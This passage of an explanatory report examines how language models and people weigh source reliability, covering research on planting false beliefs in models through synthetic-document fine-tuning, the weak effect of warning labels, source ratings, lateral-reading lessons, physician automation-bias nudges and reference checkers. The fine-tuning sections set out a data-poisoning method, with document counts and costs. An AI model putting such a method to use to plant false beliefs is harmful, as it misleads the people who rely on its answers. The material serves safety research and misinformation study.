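The model only had to recall what a chatbot did. Berglund and colleagues also tried to make the model behave as the more reliable outlet had described, but their early results were inconclusive.

### How researchers plant a false fact

Most falsehoods on the web appear without other text showing which source to believe. Synthetic-document fine-tuning is closer to this situation. Researchers choose a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F, and have a language model describe a world in which it is true. The model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers from that world, in which the claim is mostly taken for granted. The researchers fine-tune a second model on these documents. They developed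 the method to create models with known false beliefs for safety tests, but it also shows what happens when many official-looking documents contain the same false claim.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80.

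A model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so the researchers measured the depth of belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** They set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
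- **Internal representation:** They trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal numbers, then checked on which side the planted fact fell.

"Belief" here means that a model behaves, and to some extent computes, as if a statement were true. The results depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with:

| Type of fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
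| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; a stricter classifier could not tell it from true facts |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; the classifier missed three of five such facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Took hold in behaviour, but the classifier detected it |
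| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile when challenged |

The first row overstates the method's effect, because the model often preferred the false version even before the training. The stricter classifier test also used a smaller model, and the classifier may have detected some planted facts from traces of the documents' style. But belief in the plausible facts remained strong in the other tests. Telling the model that it had learned something false lowered belief only slightly. Longer deliberation made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, which changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

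The obvious falsehoods produced inconsistent results. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of disbelief inside models by translating their intermediate computations into words and counting terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms appeared when a model processed false facts it had not been fine-tuned on, but not when it processed the false fact it had been fine-tuned on.

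Planted facts may influence a model's decisions less than its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content about capital cities and also used the models' answers to choose cards in a game. The models gave the false answer to direct questions 96% to 100% of the time, but their rate of false choices in the game was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than that of models trained on matching true documents.

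Models can also repeat a misleading claim from their training text without repeating its details. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models wrote that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated number. This happened even when the training text kept the misleading wording but gave the number as 24. An audit that checked only the number would have missed the false claim.

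### Famous names made no difference

Institutional-sounding text often gets its authority from the names in it. To test whether these names matter, Slocum and colleagues revised their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, believable invented ones in another, and nobody recognisable in a third. All three versions planted the false facts about equally well. A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief in the false facts on some measures.

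The effect of technical language is hard to interpret. The drop was largest in a test that used very technical wording, so the model may have done better when the test resembled its training text. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. Stating the false fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other clearly helped.

By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that when models answer from supplied documents, most favour government agencies over anonymous accounts. But Schuster's models also had two conflicting versions to choose from, while all of Slocum's training documents supported the same false fact. A model might still favour the famous institution if its training documents disagreed.

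### Warnings that work only when the model reads them

A notice that a document is false is a clearer sign of unreliability than a source's name. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the models' belief in obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones.

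When the researchers gave the models a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the document as false. But training on the same document still led them to treat its claim as true.

*Negation Neglect* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, measures this effect. Belief in false claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4% after training on ordinary documents that asserted them, and to 88.6% after training on documents that flagged them as false. The flags removed only about 4% of the increase. If we treat the unflagged documents as those a model should accept and the flagged ones as those it should reject, d′ is about 0.23. This measures only the response to warnings, since the unflagged claims were false too.

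The training loss may explain why a warning does so little. The warning takes up a few lines, but the document then repeats the false claim many times, and training on each repetition makes the model assign the claim a higher probability. A model could in principle learn to expect the claim only after a warning, but the loss doesn't require it to treat text with and without a warning differently.

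A marker on training documents can affect when a model mentions a fact more than whether it treats the fact as true. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless marker at the top of each document and did not train the model to predict it. This made the model much less likely to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations, but hardly changed its answers to questions about the subject.

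An instruction to pretend was more effective. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by listing the false facts and telling the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer showed the false belief. The same instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suspect that the conversations trained the model to play a role without changing its normal answers.

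Putting the negation inside the claim may help too, though the evidence from Krasheninnikov and colleagues is mixed. In a side experiment, they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model took in more from the "is" statements when asked who a string stood for. This difference did not appear on questions about that person's life, such as the country they had lived in.

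Models can also trust an unreliable source when they are told how often it is right. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models received a hint on multiple-choice questions, along with a statement of how often its source was right. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated figure was 0%, although a source that is always wrong should have moved them away from it.

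### Do the results conflict?

The tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed what a model learned, while much plainer warnings from Slocum and colleagues mostly did not. The two results are easier to reconcile once we look at what else was in the training text:

| Experiment | Other training text shows which label to trust | Training includes a rival version of the claim | Effect of the label |
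|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Yes, in the first stage | No | Small |
| Slocum and colleagues | No | No | Mostly limited to obvious falsehoods |

In the first two experiments, relying on the better label helped the model predict other training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such results as an inference. The model's other training data agree with one source and contradict the other, and the best explanation is that the first source is reliable. The warnings in the third experiment came with no such evidence. The model had to apply what it had already learned about the word "false", and it apparently did so only when asked to assess a document.

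The size of the effect also matters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues never found that models completely ignored definitions tagged as unreliable. Even in the first stage, the model took in some of the wrong definitions, which slightly worsened its answers. A fall in belief from 92.4% to 88.6% is consistent with models modestly discounting text labelled unreliable. Models may "trust more reliable sources", in the words of the paper's title, while still believing most of what less reliable ones say.

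Sutradhar and Roger show that a label can have a strong effect when training supports it consistently. They trained a single model on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked slot before the text. They tested the model by putting new false facts in the slot. Before training, the model treated these facts as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. It usually rejected the fact or mentioned where it had come from. The share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

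That model had learned to believe whatever appeared in the slot, because the documents that followed had always agreed with it. When a user pushed back, its belief was weaker than that of models trained on a single fact. Still, the result suggests that a developer could teach a model to rely on a label, though the label would be only as trustworthy as the process for deciding which text gets it.

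Researchers could test this account directly by adding a first stage to the training with warnings, in which other documents consistently contradict the flagged claims and support the unflagged ones. If the problem was a lack of evidence about the label, warnings on new claims should then have a larger effect.

### From one false fact to the whole web

Fine-tuning on one fact is a poor approximation of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a large part of the web. In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, half of the documents repeated a single false story, and none of the others were included to contradict it. In pretraining, the model would see cookbooks as well as hoaxes, and the cookbooks would keep moving it back towards the correct oven temperature of 350°F.

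Such concentrated training also has side effects. Without precautions, the models brought up their planted fact in conversations about other things. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training leaves traces researchers can detect inside the model, and that attempts to reduce them also change how strongly the model believes the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The models' readiness to believe planted facts may therefore come partly from the training method rather than from how models normally learn.

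In pretraining data, unlike in the warning experiments, a reliable site's claims tend to agree with many other documents, so learning which sites are reliable may help a model predict other web text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their effect was stronger in larger models, but they tested it only on toy data, not on the web text that real models learn from.

Even so, a false claim may not need half the training data. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Two thousand documents amount to about a million fragments, or one in 100,000 in a pretraining run of 100 billion. It is unclear whether that many would be enough among so much other text. Bixonimania started with only two blog posts and two preprints, which is another reason to suspect that the chatbots' early answers came from live search.

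Most work on source labels in pretraining aims to make models learn faster, not to test which sources they believe. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models given each document's web address before its text and trained on 60 billion tokens matched the test performance of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Labels for topic and quality brought no noticeable gain, though *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores also help if they are detailed enough. The address evidently gives a model useful information about the text that follows, but that information could be about subject or style, so faster learning is not evidence that a model believes a health agency over a blog.

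Developers make part of the choice themselves, before training begins. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that many of them filter web pages with simple models that select text resembling Wikipedia and other high-quality sources. Such a filter removes a lot of junk, but it scores pages by their wording, so a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia has a good chance of getting through.

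## What improves judgement rather than lowering trust in everything?

The *Bad News* game only made people believe less of everything, which does not improve judgement. A study of a remedy can rule out this effect only by reporting results for sound and unsound material separately, and few do.

### Teaching people to leave the page

Wineburg and his colleagues watched fact-checkers at work and turned the fact-checkers' habits into lessons. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), a team that included Wineburg, tested some of these lessons in *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*. The 87 students, who were taking an online nutrition course at an American public university, completed four one-hour modules of videos, exercises and recordings of a researcher evaluating sources on screen. In one exercise they judged an article from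 the American Council on Science and Health, which calls itself a pro-science consumer group but takes money from companies with a stake in the debates it joins, such as the one over taxes on sugary drinks.

The students' average test score rose from 3.95 out of 13 before the modules to 7.08 after them. The questions were about social and political topics, so the students had to apply the method outside nutrition. In one question, students had to judge whether a website was a trustworthy source on global warming, and were told they could search elsewhere. The site was either friendsofscience.org or co2science.org. Both reject the scientific consensus, and a search shows that both have received money from fossil fuel companies.

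| How students judged the climate site | Before (of 87) | After (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted at least one other site | 3 | 67 |
| Trusted ".org" or another feature of the address | 23 | 7 |
| Took links or citations as a sign of reliability | 21 | 7 |
| Went by design or layout | 14 | 4 |
| Relied on the "About" page | 14 | 2 |

After the course, 67 students left the page to search, and 36 of them found a sound reason to doubt the site. The other 31 decided it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Before the course, only two students had searched and correctly questioned the site.

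Both climate sites were unreliable, so a student who distrusted every website would also have rejected them. The scoring partly guards against this, because students earned nothing for rejecting a site over its advertisements or layout, and full marks required relevant evidence about the organisation behind it. But most organisations have funders and critics, and students who have just learned to look for them might reject a reliable site too.

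Three other questions are better suited to measuring how well students tell better sources from worse ones, because they asked students to choose between two sources. In one, the choice was between a page at a Duke University web address and Wikipedia's article on gun politics. Wikipedia was the better place to start, because it linked to reliable references while the other page's content came from an unreliable organisation. General distrust doesn't help students make such a choice. However, Breakstone and colleagues report these answers only as part of the total score.

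The study also had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. Two classes took the two versions of the test in opposite orders, which rules out an easier second version as the explanation but not practice. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) later found that students in high-school classes that received such lessons improved more than students in classes that did not, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

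Breakstone and colleagues do not know how long the improvement lasted or whether students checked sources in everyday life. The test's suggested time for the climate site was about eight minutes, and few people would spend that long on a page they found while looking for something else.

### Warning physicians about particular answers

The researchers who had tested AI-trained physicians with faulty advice then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two warning cues.

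The trial's registry entry, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the two cues. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, and the other was a colour for each recommendation. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. The colour was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85%, and the colour would be red.

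The accuracy reminder was the same for every case, so unless it prompted physicians to check more carefully, it could only make them more or less trusting overall. The colours varied from case to case, so they could help physicians decide which advice to doubt, much as coloured figures helped people choosing cars. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one worked.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide even though the group recruited more than the planned 50 participants. The score depended heavily on the final diagnosis. The best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while each correct supporting or opposing finding earned 1 (Syfrah, 2026, another copy of the registry entry).

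In the group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If they did as much harm here, the cues prevented about half of it. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

The abstract gives no separate result for the cases where ChatGPT was right. It also doesn't specify whether the 7.6 points cover all six cases, and the registry describes the main aim as better reasoning on cases with flawed advice. If the figure does cover all six, very different effects could have produced it. Here are two invented examples:

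| Change in score (percentage points) | Cues help only with wrong advice | Cues cause general doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with wrong advice | +15.2 | +20.0 |
| Cases with right advice | 0 | −4.8 |
| Average if half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Average if a tenth of the advice is wrong | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the last column, the same cues that raised scores in the trial would lower them in a hospital where ChatGPT was usually right. The researchers planned to compare results by the colour of the signal, which should help settle this. They have also promised to release the participants' data once the paper is published.

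General doubt is a real possibility because the rule for green was so strict that a correct recommendation with 98% average confidence would still have come with an orange warning.

The colours may also have worked better in the trial than they would in practice, because the researchers planted the errors and other models may have detected them easily. A model may assign high confidence to its own mistakes, and models trained on similar text may share them. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own.

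### Giving experts something to check

Explanations may also help experts judge AI advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* compared formats of advice to physicians. Step-by-step reasoning was associated with larger gains in performance than a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers think the reasoning made it easier to judge whether the model was right, which would be an improvement in discrimination. The pattern was similar for general radiologists and subspecialists.

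In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations mainly made people more accepting, but many participants did not know enough to check them. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid around the lung can check the scan. This may explain the different results, though the two studies also used different tasks and kinds of explanation.

When people see the advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. Forming an opinion beforehand gives physicians something to compare the advice with, but the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still adopted some of the AI's mistakes. Deferring less is an improvement only if physicians still accept correct advice.

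### Ratings beside links

Source ratings save readers the search that lateral reading requires, because someone else has already investigated the site and the verdict appears beside the link. In 2022, Aslett and colleagues published a randomised experiment with NewsGuard's browser extension, which adds such ratings to search results and social media feeds. On average, the ratings had little effect on the quality of the news people read, and they did not reduce belief in false claims. The people who read the most unreliable news showed signs of improvement.

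Accurate ratings could still have a small average effect if most people rarely come across badly rated sites or ignore the ratings when they do. To find out whether ratings help people tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, researchers would have to record which claims people accept from each, with and without ratings. Some of the reliable sites should look amateurish.

Developers can now use ratings inside chatbots, either to show to users or to choose sources before the model writes its answer. The second use can work even if readers pay no attention to the ratings, but only if the system acts on them. Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's data for Copilot, yet Copilot supplied almost all the links to the Pravda network in the test by Alyukov and colleagues.

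Ratings also apply to whole sites, but readers need to judge individual claims. A good rating for *The New York Times* would not have helped readers spot Jayson Blair's fabrications, and a new site may not have a rating.

### How a reference checker works

Tests of remedies for software, like tests on people, often don't show whether a remedy improves judgement or only lowers trust. For example, model judges caught some of their own errors when asked to review their verdicts, but the invented citations in that test appeared only in wrong answers. Other remedies, such as putting a negation inside a false claim in training text, have had mixed results. Reference checkers are easier to assess, because a person can usually find out whether a reference is correct and compare that with the software's verdict.

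A reference checker extracts the references from a paper and splits each into parts, such as the title, authors, year and DOI. It then searches for each work in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, which holds records that publishers register, and DBLP, which covers computer science. The checker compares the reference with the closest record it found. If too little matches, it flags the reference for a person to look up.

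Real works can fail at each of these steps. The software may run two references together when it reads a PDF, or mistake part of the journal's name for the title. A local health authority's report from 1994 may not be in any of the databases, and an existing record may lack an author or give the wrong year. Obscure works are more likely to fail because fewer databases cover them.

More lenient matching will reduce the number of real works the checker wrongly flags, but it only shifts the threshold, so the checker will also accept more fakes that resemble real titles. Searching more databases can make the checker better at telling real works from fakes, because a real but obscure work is more likely to be found, while an invented one should still be missing. This doesn't help when a fake has its own database entry, as at least one does on Google Scholar.

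### What the tools got right and wrong

Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers in 2026 on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 to be sound and 33 to have problems. The table adds d′, counting a flagged problem as a success and a flagged sound reference as an error:

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Discrimination (d′) |
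|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.4 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.7 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.1 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but wrongly flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, mainly because it flagged fewer references overall, and it missed nearly half of the problem references. HalRef flagged sound and problem references at about the same rate, so it could not distinguish them on this test.

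The test was too small to rank the leading tools with confidence, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. Some tools were also tested outside their specialty. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one language technology conference, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, mostly of computing research. The problem references included real works with a wrong author, DOI or journal as well as works that could not be found, so a tool that missed one had not necessarily accepted an invented work.

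Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for initial screening but that a person must check whatever they flag. They also warn against using general AI-text detectors for this job, because these do not check whether a reference exists.

### Is the check worth the time?

In the test, about a third of the references had problems, but in most papers the share is far smaller. Suppose a tool flags every fake reference but also half of the real ones. If a paper has 40 references and an editor needs two minutes to look up each flagged one, the editor would spend about 40 minutes per paper checking real references.

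In early 2026, about one PubMed-indexed paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference. At that rate, the editor would work for about 185 hours to find one affected paper (277 × 40 minutes). At the *Review of International Political Economy*, where Alison Johnston rejected about a quarter of submissions over fake references, it would take less than three hours. A tool that wrongly flagged only 5% of real references would cut both figures by nine-tenths:

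| Real references wrongly flagged | Time per affected paper, if one in 277 has a fake | Time per affected paper, if one in four has a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 18 hours | 16 minutes |

Suppose that a fake reference in print takes up a total of 20 hours of other people's time, including readers who search for the work and editors who correct the record. Johnston should then use even the less accurate tool. A journal where only one paper in 277 has a fake reference should wait for the more accurate tool, which would save only slightly more time than it takes to use.

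The two minutes and the 20 hours are guesses, and a fake that supported a wrong drug dose could do far more harm. The one-in-277 rate is a minimum for published papers, so submissions probably contain more fakes.

Authors can check references with less effort than editors can, because they should already have the cited works at hand. Penalties give authors a reason to check. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* news report that the preprint server arXiv will ban researchers who use hallucinated references.

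### A real reference can still be a bad one

Even a perfect reference checker would confirm only that a work exists and that its details are correct. The five tools compare bibliographic records, so they don't test whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. They would probably have passed the *Cureus* article's reference to a bixonimania preprint, because the preprint was online at the time. A reference to a real trial of a painkiller in adults would also pass if it were cited as evidence for a dose in children.

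To catch that mistake, someone has to read the trial report and check who took part. Software could help by finding the relevant passage, but if a language model then decided whether the passage supported the claim, official-sounding wording could sway it, as it can other model judges.
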